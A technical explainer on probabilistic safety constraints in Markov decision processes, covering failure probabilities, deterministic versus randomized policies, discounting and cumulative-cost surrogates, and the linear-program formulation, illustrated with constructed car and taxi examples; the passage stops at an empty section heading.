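# Probabilistic safety constraints in Markov decision processes and the search for deterministic policies optimal in every state

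## Markov decision processes, failure probabilities and kinds of policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A constrained MDP adds a limit on another quantity, here the probability of failure (a self-driving car crashing, for example). The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping that probability within a threshold.

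Without a limit on the probability of failure, one fixed policy that assigns a single action to each state is optimal wherever the agent starts. Adding the limit removes this guarantee because of how the choices made in different states affect one another.

### The model and its two quantities

Take a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) for the reward that the action earns. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing. The value of state s under π is the expected sum of all future rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1:

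V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V(s) is at most 1/(1 − γ), so even an endless run has a finite value. When there is more than one policy, V(s; π) denotes the value of s under policy π.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, end each run at a terminal state and mark some terminal states as failures. The process can equally run forever if the terminal states are absorbing, so that it never leaves them and earns no more reward there. The failure probability P(s) is the probability of ever reaching a failure state from s under policy π. It equals 1 in a failure state and 0 in every other terminal state.

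Both quantities obey a Bellman equation, which ties the figure for one state to the figures for its possible successors. For a policy that picks action a in the non-terminal state s, with both sums running over s′:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) P(s′)

In a constructed example, a car on a long road crashes in each minute of driving with probability 0.01, arrives with probability 0.09 and drives on with probability 0.9. The probability P that it eventually crashes satisfies P = 0.01 + 0.9 P, so P = 0.1.

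The second equation has no discount factor γ, and Lee and colleagues insist on leaving it out. With γ = 0.95, the equation would give the same car a crash probability of about 0.066, which is a third too low, because discounting gives crashes late in the trip less weight than early ones. Discounting makes sense for money or travel time, but it is an error when calculating the probability of a crash.

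*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equation for V has exactly one solution, because each pass through its right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. The equation for P has no γ, so it can have more than one solution. For a car that stays safely parked forever, it becomes P = P, which every number from 0 to 1 solves. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) deals with such spurious solutions at length. The true failure probability is always the smallest solution, which is 0 for the parked car, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists.

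### Kinds of policy

A deterministic policy chooses one action in each situation, while a randomized policy gives probabilities over actions. Policies also differ in what information defines a situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it applies the same rule on every visit to that state. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, uses this wider class, in which a deterministic policy assigns one action to each observed history. Policies that depend on the current state and the time step fall between these two classes, and Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, count them among the Markov policies.

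Whether a policy is deterministic is independent of whether it is stationary. For example, a driver who overtakes at every second opportunity follows a deterministic, history-dependent policy, while one who tosses a coin at each opportunity follows a randomized, stationary policy. Over a long trip both overtake at about half of their opportunities, but only the first driver's next move can be predicted from the previous ones.

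Deterministic stationary policies are by far the smallest of these classes. With 20 states and 3 actions in each, there are 3²⁰ of them, or about 3.5 billion. Randomized policies, by contrast, form a continuum, and the number of possible histories grows without bound as the run gets longer.

### Two guarantees without a constraint

Since the deterministic stationary policies are finite in number, any given starting state has a best one among them. That a single policy should be best for all starting states at once is much less obvious. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), which turns the textbook proof into steps that a computer can check, treats this as the critical question. Two facts answer it for finite MDPs:

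1. One deterministic stationary policy maximizes V(s) from every state s.
2. One deterministic stationary policy minimizes P(s) from every state s.

In both cases the competition includes randomized and history-dependent policies.

The first fact rests on an argument about improvement. Start with any deterministic stationary policy π and work out V(s; π) for every state. Suppose that in some state s there is an action a for which

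r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′; π) > V(s; π),

so that taking a once and then going back to π beats following π throughout. Let π′ be the policy that always takes a in s and agrees with π everywhere else. Then π′ is at least as good as π from every state, for the following reason. Take one step by π′ and then collect the old values. The result is higher than before in s and unchanged in all other states. Now take two steps by π′ before collecting the old values. The successors' figures are at least as high as they were, and they enter the sum with weights T that are never negative, so the result cannot fall. The same holds for three steps, for four and so on, and as the number of steps grows, γ shrinks the contribution of the old values to nothing. What remains is the value of π′. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) carries the argument through in a more general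 setting, in which the discount varies from state to state.

Because those weights are non-negative, raising the value of a state s cannot lower the value of any other state. A state that leads to s gains in proportion to its chance of reaching s, and a state that never leads to s is unaffected. The agent can therefore improve each state separately, with no trade-offs between them.

Repeat the improvement for as long as some state allows it. Each round yields a strictly better policy, so none recurs, and the procedure must stop. When it does, every state satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

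V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

which, as Belomestny and colleagues show, again has only one solution, the highest value attainable from each state. Randomizing adds nothing, because an average of the bracketed terms cannot exceed the largest of them. Remembering the past adds nothing either, since the future depends only on the present state and on what the agent does next.

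The agent must know which state it is in. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that the guarantee fails in general under partial observation, where the agent receives only a signal that several states may share. The agent must then choose the same way in every state that shares the signal, and a change that helps in one of them can hurt in another.

For failure probabilities the weights are just as harmless, but the step-by-step improvement can get stuck. Picture a parked car whose current policy is to drive off a cliff, so that P = 1. Staying parked for one step leads back to the same state, which still carries the figure 1, so staying looks no better than driving. The way round this is to begin with P*, the smallest solution of

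P(s) = min over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) P(s′),

and to choose in each state an action that attains the minimum. A technical report, *J-P* (2024), proves that this one policy achieves P* in every state. (The proof there covers total accumulated cost, and failure probability is the case in which reaching failure costs 1 and everything else is free.)

P* solves the chosen policy's Bellman equation, and that policy's true failure probability is the smallest solution of the equation, so it is at most P*. For any stationary policy π, replacing the action in each state with the best available one for a single step can only lower the values P(s; π) or leave them unchanged. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, values with that property are at least P*(s) in every state, because P* is the smallest solution of the Bellman optimality equation. Policies with memory do no better, as Chatterjee and colleagues also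 note.

Laurenti and Lahijanian study the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, in systems whose states may be continuous. Working backwards from the last step, they show that a deterministic policy is still enough, but its choice of action may depend on the time left as well as on the state.

### Adding the threshold

The two guarantees usually concern two different policies. The car that never leaves the garage minimizes P and earns nothing. What a designer wants lies somewhere between the extremes, and the basic constrained problem expresses this with a threshold θ on the failure probability from the starting state s₀:

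maximize V(s₀; π) over policies π, subject to P(s₀; π) ≤ θ.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The usual definition of a constrained MDP places limits on expected cumulative costs. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. Failure probability is an expected cumulative cost if the agent incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. Limits can also take other forms, such as a limit that holds in every state.

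*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) cites a theorem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs that if a feasible policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal. But the theorem concerns one starting state, the optimal policy may be randomized, and reward and cost have the same discount, whereas here V is discounted and P is not.

In a minimal constructed example of the problem, the agent makes one choice in s₀ and then the run ends. The agent receives the reward whether or not it fails, and θ = 0.1.

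| Action | V(s₀) | P(s₀) | Within θ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Middle | 6 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Safe | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The risky action maximizes V, and the safe action minimizes P. Under the constraint, the best deterministic choice is the middle action, which has a value of 6 and a failure probability 0.02 below the limit. A policy that mixes actions could use that remaining 0.02 to earn more reward.

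The best value a deterministic policy can achieve also changes in jumps as the limit θ varies. It is 6 for any θ from 0.08 up to but not including 0.2, so relaxing the limit from 0.1 to 0.19 doesn't improve it. Tightening the limit from 0.08 to 0.079 lowers it to 4.

### Why designers want determinism, and safety in every state

Requiring a policy to be deterministic can reduce reward, so the requirement needs another justification. Lee and colleagues, whose main concern is autonomous driving, want deterministic policies so that people can explain what the system does. An engineer or a court can check the explanation "the car braked because it was in this state" against the policy. They would be less satisfied to hear that the car braked because it drew a random number below 0.3, even if that were true. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds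 that deterministic policies are easier to implement and help several agents to coordinate. Montenegro and colleagues mention reliability, safety and traceability.

The need for repeatable tests is a weaker reason to prefer deterministic policies than it first appears. *Retriever* (2026), on software for robots, points out that a randomized policy becomes deterministic once its random numbers count as part of the input. An engineer who records those numbers can replay the same decisions. A deterministic policy also doesn't make whole test runs repeatable, because the environment is still random. Determinism helps the tester more with coverage, because one visit to a state reveals everything that a deterministic stationary policy will ever do there. If a randomized policy takes a dangerous action on average once in a thousand visits, the tester needs about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of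 seeing it even once. Access to the policy's probabilities would solve that problem, but a driver in the lane next to a self-driving car would still have to guess what the car will do now.

A limit on P(s₀) applies to an average over everything that may happen after the start, so a policy can meet it and still be dangerous in some states. Suppose a self-driving car meets fog on 5% of its trips and always crashes in fog, while on all other trips it crashes with probability 0.04. Then P(s₀) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088, and the car passes at θ = 0.1 even though it crashes every time it meets fog. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the self-driving company Nuro, object in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* that limits on expected risk leave room for dangerous behavior in rare states. They instead impose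 the constraints in all reachable states.

Lee and colleagues also want the agent to take the best-performing safe action in every state and, where no safe action exists, "the least unsafe action". On a real road, other drivers or the weather can put a car in a position from which no policy keeps the risk below θ, and a rule that only declares such a state infeasible doesn't tell the car what to do. Without a constraint, the theory provides a single deterministic policy that is optimal in every state. With the constraint, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) still knew of no off-the-shelf method that fully met their requirement when they wrote a follow-up paper, *Uniformly Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

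## What a probabilistic safety constraint can mean

The limit P(s₀) ≤ θ is one of several requirements that researchers call safety constraints, and a policy that satisfies one can violate another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common formulations. The main ones differ in whether they limit an average or a probability, and whether they apply to single steps or whole runs.

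### The main kinds of limit

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, B is a budget, H is the last step of a fixed horizon, F is the set of failure states and Pr denotes probability. Sums are over all steps t of a run. In the invented examples below, an electric car uses battery charge (the cost) and can crash (a failure).

| Constraint | Formula | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ B | Average charge used stays within B, and later use counts for less |
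| Probability of ever failing | Pr(sₜ in F for some t) ≤ θ | At most a share θ of drives ever end in a crash |
| Joint chance constraint | Pr(sₜ in F for some t ≤ H) ≤ θ | The same, but only crashes up to step H count |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | Pr(Σ cₜ > B) ≤ θ | At most a share θ of trips need more charge than B |
| Almost-sure constraint | Pr(Σ cₜ ≤ B) = 1 | No trip needs more than B in total |
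| Anytime constraint | Pr(c₀ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t) = 1 | No trip has used more than B at any point on the way |

A limit on expected cost lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. Suppose the battery holds 10 kWh. One route always uses 9 kWh, while another uses 5 kWh on 80% of trips and 20 kWh on the rest. The second route averages 8 kWh, so it looks better under a limit on the (undiscounted) average, but it strands the car on one trip in five. A limit of θ = 0.1 on the probability of exceeding the budget rules out the second route and allows the first. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses an electric car's battery to illustrate a limit on total cost, and distinguishes limits on the expected total from limits on the probability of exceeding a threshold.

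The horizon also matters. A car that crashes with probability 0.001 in each minute crashes within the first hour with probability 0.058. If it never stops driving, it eventually crashes with probability 1. A joint chance constraint over one hour does not limit the danger the car is in when the hour ends, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still leave the car at the top of a hill without brakes.

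A "joint" constraint covers all steps together, rather than limiting each step separately. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, bound the probability of being in a given state at each point in time. They consider vehicles that search a disaster area and should rarely enter certain regions. Such limits make sense for a large swarm, where the probability is roughly the share of vehicles in the region at that moment, but they give little protection to a single vehicle. Suppose that each of 100 steps may be unsafe with probability at most 0.01. If every run has exactly one unsafe step, equally likely to be any of the 100, the policy meets every limit although no run is safe. If instead 1% of runs are unsafe at every step and the rest are always safe, the policy meets the same limits and 99% of runs are safe.

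Almost-sure and anytime constraints allow no risk of exceeding the budget. The almost-sure constraint sets θ = 0 in the limit on the probability that the total exceeds the budget. It is stricter than a limit on the expected total (*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). McMahan's anytime constraint applies to every partial sum, so it differs from the almost-sure constraint only if costs can be negative. For example, suppose a car with a budget of 10 kWh uses 12 kWh, recharges 6 kWh and then uses another 3 kWh. Its total of 9 kWh is within the budget, but it would have run flat before reaching the charger.

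Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints usually increase safety and reduce reward. They can also be impossible to meet. If every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk that no policy can remove, no policy is feasible, and the constraint can't be used to choose between a policy with that risk and one with a risk of one in ten.

### When a probability is an expected cost

The failure probability, as mentioned earlier, is the expected total of an undiscounted cost of 1 on entering a failure state. This holds if failure states are absorbing, because the agent can then enter F only once. For a run that starts outside F, the total cost N is therefore 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and

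E[N] = 1 · Pr(N = 1) + 0 · Pr(N = 0) = P(s₀).

The expected cost of taking action a in a non-failure state s is the sum of T(s′ | s, a) over the failure states s′. This cost depends only on s and a, as a constrained MDP requires, so the limit P(s₀) ≤ θ is an expectation constraint with budget θ.

The argument needs a small change when the agent can recover from a violation, as a speeding car can by slowing down. Let xₜ be 1 if the state at step t is safe and 0 if it isn't. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a fully safe run as the expectation of the product of all the xₜ. A product is not a sum of costs, but one minus the product is. For a run of three steps,

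1 − x₀x₁x₂ = (1 − x₀) + x₀(1 − x₁) + x₀x₁(1 − x₂),

and longer runs follow the same pattern. Each term on the right equals 1 only if the first violation happens at that step. The joint chance constraint is thus an expectation constraint in which only the first violation costs anything. To apply that cost, the state has to include a yes-or-no flag for whether a violation has already happened.

For the probability of exceeding a budget, a single flag isn't enough. Suppose the car reaches a junction either by a busy road that uses 6 kWh or by a clear road that uses 2 kWh, each with probability 0.5. From the junction it can take a fast road that uses 6 kWh or a slow road that uses 2 kWh. The budget is again 10 kWh. Compare two policies:

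- The careful policy takes the slow road after the busy one and the fast road after the clear one. Every trip uses 8 kWh, and none exceeds the budget.
- The careless policy takes the fast road after the busy one and the slow road after the clear one. Trips use 12 kWh or 4 kWh, and half of them exceed the budget.

Both policies take the fast road from the junction half the time and the slow road the other half. Their expected total cost is therefore the same, whatever cost a designer assigns to each state and action. But one policy exceeds the budget with probability 0 and the other with probability 0.5, so the probability of exceeding the budget cannot be expressed as the expected total of any such cost.

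Adding the accumulated cost to the state solves the problem. The junction after 6 kWh and the junction after 2 kWh become different states, any total above 10 kWh becomes an absorbing failure state, and the identity for P(s₀) applies again. No cost is negative here, so a car that has exceeded the budget cannot get back under it. Tracking the remaining budget works equally well, and Wachi and colleagues use it to turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step. Either way the model gets larger, because each original state needs a copy for every total the agent might have accumulated on reaching it.

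The term "chance constraint" can mean a limit on the probability of either entering a failure state or exceeding a budget. McMahan describes chance constraints as provably impossible to approximate efficiently with deterministic policies, but classifies avoiding dangerous states as an expectation constraint, which can be approximated efficiently. Before applying a result about chance constraints, a designer has to check which event it concerns and what information the state includes.

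Temporal logic can also express such requirements as formulas about how a run unfolds over time. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilistic computation tree logic, in which the formula P≥p(□φ) requires that, with probability at least p, the condition φ holds in every state of the run. With p = 1 − θ, this is a joint chance constraint. They give each violation of φ a positive cost, so a run satisfies □φ exactly when its total cost is zero. The requirement becomes Pr(Σ cₜ = 0) ≥ 1 − θ, which is the limit on exceeding a budget with B = 0, and the only memory needed is a flag recording whether φ has been violated. For more complex formulas, such as "after a warning light, the car stops before the next junction", the state must record how much of the condition the run has met so far. Belzner and Wirsing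 also specify how confident the designer must be that the policy meets the requirement, because a learner estimates probabilities from a limited number of runs.

### How discounting hides late failures

Many algorithms discount cost the same way they discount reward. This is convenient because the designer can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and treat the result as an ordinary reward. But discounting makes late crashes count for less than early ones, as it did for the car on the long road.

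With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of a failure, and one at step 230 counts as slightly less than 0.1. A policy that is certain to crash at step 230 therefore meets a limit of 0.1 on expected discounted failures, although its true failure probability is 1. Discounting also makes a policy look safer if it only delays a crash. Moving the crash from step 100 to step 200 reduces its weight from 0.37 to 0.13, even if the crash is just as likely.

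With a finite horizon, the designer can work out how much protection is lost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow each step an equal share, θ/(H + 1), of the permitted risk and then discount both the violations and the shares. Without discounting, the resulting constraint guarantees a failure probability of at most θ. With discounting, it guarantees only κθ, where

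κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᴴ) / (H + 1).

For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, κ is about 1.72, so a policy trained to keep the failure probability below 0.1 may have a failure probability as high as 0.172. The worst case is a policy whose only violations come at step 100, where discounting gives them the least weight. For H = 1,000, κ is above 2,000, so the same bound is over 200 and guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

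Mestres and colleagues discount anyway because it worked better in their experiments, including those with a humanoid robot and a small drone. Dividing each step's share by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Over long horizons the constraint becomes extremely strict, because the guarantee must hold even if all violations come late.

### How adding up risks exaggerates them

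Another common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of a violation at each step. Boole's inequality says that the probability of at least one violation is never more than this sum:

Pr(sₜ in F for some t ≤ H) ≤ Σ Pr(sₜ in F), with the sum running from t = 0 to H.

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping it below θ also keeps the joint probability below θ. According to Wachi and colleagues, Masahiro Ono and co-workers used this approximation in 2015 in work on robots for space exploration. The approximation is conservative, and how conservative it is depends on how violations are spread across runs.

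Suppose a speed sensor fails on 2% of trips, and the car speeds only on those trips, for ten minutes in a row. The probability that a trip includes speeding is 0.02, well within θ = 0.1. But the probability of speeding is also 0.02 in each of the ten minutes, so Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.2, ten times the true probability. The policy would therefore violate a constraint that required the sum to be at most θ.

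Now suppose that the car speeds in each of the ten minutes with probability 0.02, independently of the other minutes. The sum is again 0.2, which is close to the true probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. The two cars have the same sum, although the second is about nine times as likely to speed during a trip.

In general, if N now counts the unsafe steps,

E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) · E[N, given that N ≥ 1].

The sum overstates the risk by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in runs that have at least one. This factor is especially large when failure states are absorbing and the designer counts every step spent in one instead of only the entry. For example, if a car has a 0.01 probability of crashing in the first of 100 minutes and no chance of crashing later, the sum is 1, because a crashed car counts as unsafe in all 100 minutes. Counting only the entry gives the correct risk of 0.01.

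### The case against cumulative-cost surrogates

In practice, designers often replace a limit on the failure probability with a limit on some cumulative cost that is easier to optimize. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a surrogate doesn't guarantee the intended probability. Under a limit on cumulative cost, they point out, every single run may contain a violation as long as the total amount stays within the threshold. They consider this unsuitable for autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. (Their own constraint also accepts some collisions if θ is above 0. They call safety on every run an ambitious goal and settle for high probability.)

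For example, a designer who wants 95% of runs to be safe might require the agent to be in safe states 95% of the time. This requirement limits the share of time that is unsafe rather than the share of runs, so a policy with five unsafe steps in every 100-step run meets it even though none of its runs is safe.

A strict enough surrogate does guarantee that the original constraint holds. Chen and colleagues require the average share of time in safe states to be at least 1 − θ/(H + 1). For θ = 0.05 and 100 steps, that is 99.95%, or at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run on average. By Boole's inequality, at most 5% of runs then contain a violation. But this surrogate also excludes some policies that meet the original constraint. The car with the faulty sensor speeds on only 2% of trips, but it averages 0.2 unsafe minutes per trip, four times what the surrogate allows.

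How much reward the stricter surrogate costs depends on the gap between two limits on the share of time in safe states. A share of at least 1 − θ/(H + 1) is enough to satisfy the joint chance constraint. A share of at least 1 − θ is necessary for it, since a policy whose runs are fully safe with probability 1 − θ is in safe states at least that much of the time. The best value under the joint constraint, V*, must therefore lie between the best values under these two surrogates. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Write V̂ for the best value under the stricter surrogate and λ̂ for its optimal Lagrange multiplier, the price that the surrogate puts on time in unsafe states. Then

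V̂ ≤ V* ≤ V̂ + λ̂ θ H/(H + 1).

The bound assumes that the agent can use any randomized policy. It shrinks as θ approaches 0 only if λ̂ doesn't grow too fast, and λ̂ is large when safety is hard to achieve. In the navigation experiments, the gap narrowed at high safety levels with a flexible class of policies but not with a more restricted one.

In their experiments, constraining the probability directly mostly worked better than using a cumulative constraint. They derived gradients of this probability that a learning algorithm can follow. One task was to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its speed below a limit at every step, with a target of 95% in both formulations. Averaged over ten training runs, the speed stayed below the limit in 84.3% of landings without any constraint, 89.0% with the cumulative constraint, and 93.3% and 95.3% with the two versions of the probability constraint.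 In CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, the probability constraint gave 99.1% safety and a return of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for the cumulative constraint.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constraint. A policy that met the stricter surrogate at θ = 0.05 would have been safe in at least 95% of runs, so the 89.0% result must come from a looser limit or from training that didn't fully satisfy the constraint. In CarGoal1 the two formulations also used different learning algorithms. The argument with five unsafe steps in every run is stronger evidence than the experiments, because it holds for any learning algorithm.

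However, the argument applies only to particular choices of cost, not to all expectation constraints. If the state records whether a violation has occurred and only the first violation incurs a cost of 1, the expected cumulative cost equals the probability of at least one violation. A designer may also want to count every violation. Ten minutes of speeding are worse than one, but a joint chance constraint treats the two trips alike, and after the first violation it gives the agent no reason to avoid the next. Belzner and Wirsing count all violations because the count gives the learner more information than a pass or fail result.

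Even under an exact limit on the failure probability, an agent may deliberately use up the failures it is permitted. If each minute of driving has a cost and a crash ends the trip, a car with θ = 0.1 can lower its average cost by crashing immediately on one trip in ten. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports this effect in simulations. In the simplest environment, runs that violated the constraint cost 0.96 on average under the standard formulation, while safe runs cost 16.38. The proposed remedy is to optimize the cost of safe runs only, which again requires a larger state. With this change, violating runs cost 6.85 and safe runs 16.23, so the agent gained less from failing. The average over all runs rose from 9.84 to 12.53 because the old average included the savings from low-cost failures.

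## Why the best constrained policy may have to randomize

In the three-action example with θ = 0.1, the best deterministic choice is the middle action, which has a value of 6. An agent can do better by tossing a fair coin and taking the risky action on heads and the safe one on tails. Its value is then ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7, and its failure probability is ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0 = 0.1, exactly the limit.

On a chart with failure probability P on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, the safe action is the point (0, 4), the middle action is (0.08, 6) and the risky action is (0.2, 10). Deterministic policies can reach only these three points, while randomized policies can reach any weighted average of them, which means every point in the triangle they form (their convex hull). The top edge of the triangle runs from safe to risky, at a height of 4 + 30P. At the limit of P = 0.1 the height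 is 7, so no policy within the limit does better than the coin toss.

The middle action lies below this edge, which has a height of 6.4 at P = 0.08, so the best mixture doesn't use it, even though it is the best deterministic action. If the middle action were worth 7 instead of 6, it would lie above the line from safe to risky. The best policy would then take it with probability 5/6 and the risky action with probability 1/6, for a value of 7.5.

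The same picture holds for processes with many steps. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) note in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* that, with finitely many states and actions, the combinations of totals that policies can achieve from a fixed start form the convex hull of those achieved by deterministic stationary policies. But even a small process has far too many such policies to plot.

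### The constrained problem as a linear program

A linear program finds the best point of the hull without listing the policies. Altman's book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, is the standard treatment. The unknowns in the program are the entries of the occupancy measure, y(s, a), which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends. Assume for now that rewards are undiscounted, like failures, and that every policy ends the run after a finite expected number of steps. The program is then

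maximize Σ r(s, a) y(s, a), summed over all s and a,

subject to

- Σ y(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every non-terminal state s′, where the left sum is over a and the right sum over s and a (the flow equations)
- Σ c(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ θ (the constraint row)
- y(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s and a.

Here μ(s′) is the probability that the run starts in s′, and c(s, a) is the probability that action a leads directly from s into a failure state. Each flow equation sets the expected number of visits to a state equal to the probability of starting there plus the expected number of transitions into it. The left side of the constraint row is the failure probability because a run can enter failure at most once.

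In a constructed example, a taxi takes one ride after another until its shift ends, and for each ride the driver chooses to go fast or slow. A fast ride earns 2. It ends in a crash with probability 0.02, the shift ends safely after it with probability 0.08, and otherwise there is another ride. A slow ride earns 1 and never ends in a crash, but it takes up so much time that the shift ends after it with probability 0.5. There is one non-terminal state and therefore one flow equation:

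y(fast) + y(slow) = 1 + 0.9 y(fast) + 0.5 y(slow).

The constraint 0.02 y(fast) ≤ 0.1 allows at most 5 fast rides on average. The flow equation gives y(slow) = 2 − 0.2 y(fast), so the total reward, 2 y(fast) + y(slow), equals 2 + 1.8 y(fast). The reward is highest, at 11, when y(fast) = 5 and y(slow) = 1.

To turn this solution into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σ y(s, b), with the sum running over all actions b.

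The taxi should go fast on each ride with probability 5/6 and slow with probability 1/6. In a state the policy never visits, the total is zero and any action will do.

We need to consider only stationary policies here. Any policy, even one that depends on the history, has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and the formula above turns that measure into a stationary policy. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations have only one solution, so the new policy has the same occupancy measure as the old one, and therefore the same reward and failure probability. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the full proof for discounted rewards.

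The deterministic stationary policies for the taxi are "always fast", which earns 20 with a failure probability of 0.2, and "always slow", which earns 2 with no risk. Only the second is permitted, and it earns the least of any policy, because the total reward is 2 + 1.8 y(fast). With θ = 0.199, a randomized policy could earn 19.91, but the best permitted deterministic stationary policy would still earn 2. According to the blog post, requiring determinism can in general reduce the reward by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. It also makes the computation harder. The linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

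### Why one constraint needs only one extra action

The linear program also limits how much randomization an optimal policy needs. Suppose there are K constraints and the policy visits n non-terminal states. The flow equations for these states and the constraint rows then give n + K linear conditions. If more than n + K entries of y are positive, there are more unknowns than conditions, so these entries can shift in some direction without changing any of the totals in the conditions. They can also shift in the opposite direction, and at least one of the two shifts doesn't lower the reward.

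We can shift the entries in that direction until one of them reaches zero, which must happen because every run ends and so the entries can't grow without limit. Repeating this leaves at most n + K positive entries. Each visited state has at least one, since the agent must act there, so at most K are left over.

An optimal stationary policy therefore needs at most K more actions than a deterministic one, counted over all states together. With a single limit on failure probability, it needs to mix two actions in at most one state. If several policies tie for the best value, though, a solver may return a blend of them that randomizes more than necessary.

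In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the bound for discounted problems, including those with countably infinite state spaces. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* gives the equivalent result for long-run averages in finite processes where each deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts.

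A policy that randomizes in only one state may still randomize often. The taxi is always in the same state, so its driver needs a new random draw for every ride. Feinberg and Shwartz also describe optimal policies that are deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step, randomizing adds at most K actions. For example, the taxi can go fast on the first six rides, go fast on the seventh with probability 0.59, and go slow from the eighth on. This policy also earns 11 with a failure probability of 0.1. It needs at most one random draw per shift, but the driver has to count rides.

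### What the linear program assumes

The argument holds only for a finite model with a feasible policy, constraints that are expected totals, and the same discount for reward and cost. If that discount γ is below 1, γ multiplies the right-hand sum in each flow equation, and runs no longer have to end. But the constraint row then discounts failures too, so it understates the risk of late crashes.

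If V is discounted and P is not, each policy has two occupancy measures, one for reward and one for failure. For a stationary policy, both measures must give the same action probabilities. That condition involves products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 result that with many constraints, each with its own discount factor, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that an optimal policy with limited randomization still exists for rewards on several time scales. This policy may depend on the time step at first, but later becomes deterministic and stationary.

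When γ = 1 and some runs never end, the flow equations can have spurious solutions, just as the equation for P can. Suppose a car would stay parked forever in a place it can't reach from the start. The flow equation for that place is y = y, which any y satisfies, so if parking earned a reward, a solution to the program could include any amount of it. Treating such a place as a terminal state removes the problem. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* doesn't assume that runs end, and still finds that randomized stationary policies are sufficient.

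Finally, the distribution of starting states must be fixed, because the right amount of randomization depends on it. In the blog post's example, only the first step counts, and an agent that starts on the left can stay or move right. Moving earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second quantity whose average must not fall below 0. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. If all runs start on the left, the agent must never move. If three quarters start there, it should move with probability 1/3. If half start there, it can always move, because the runs that start on the right offset the −1 scores.

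### Randomizing at every visit or drawing a policy once

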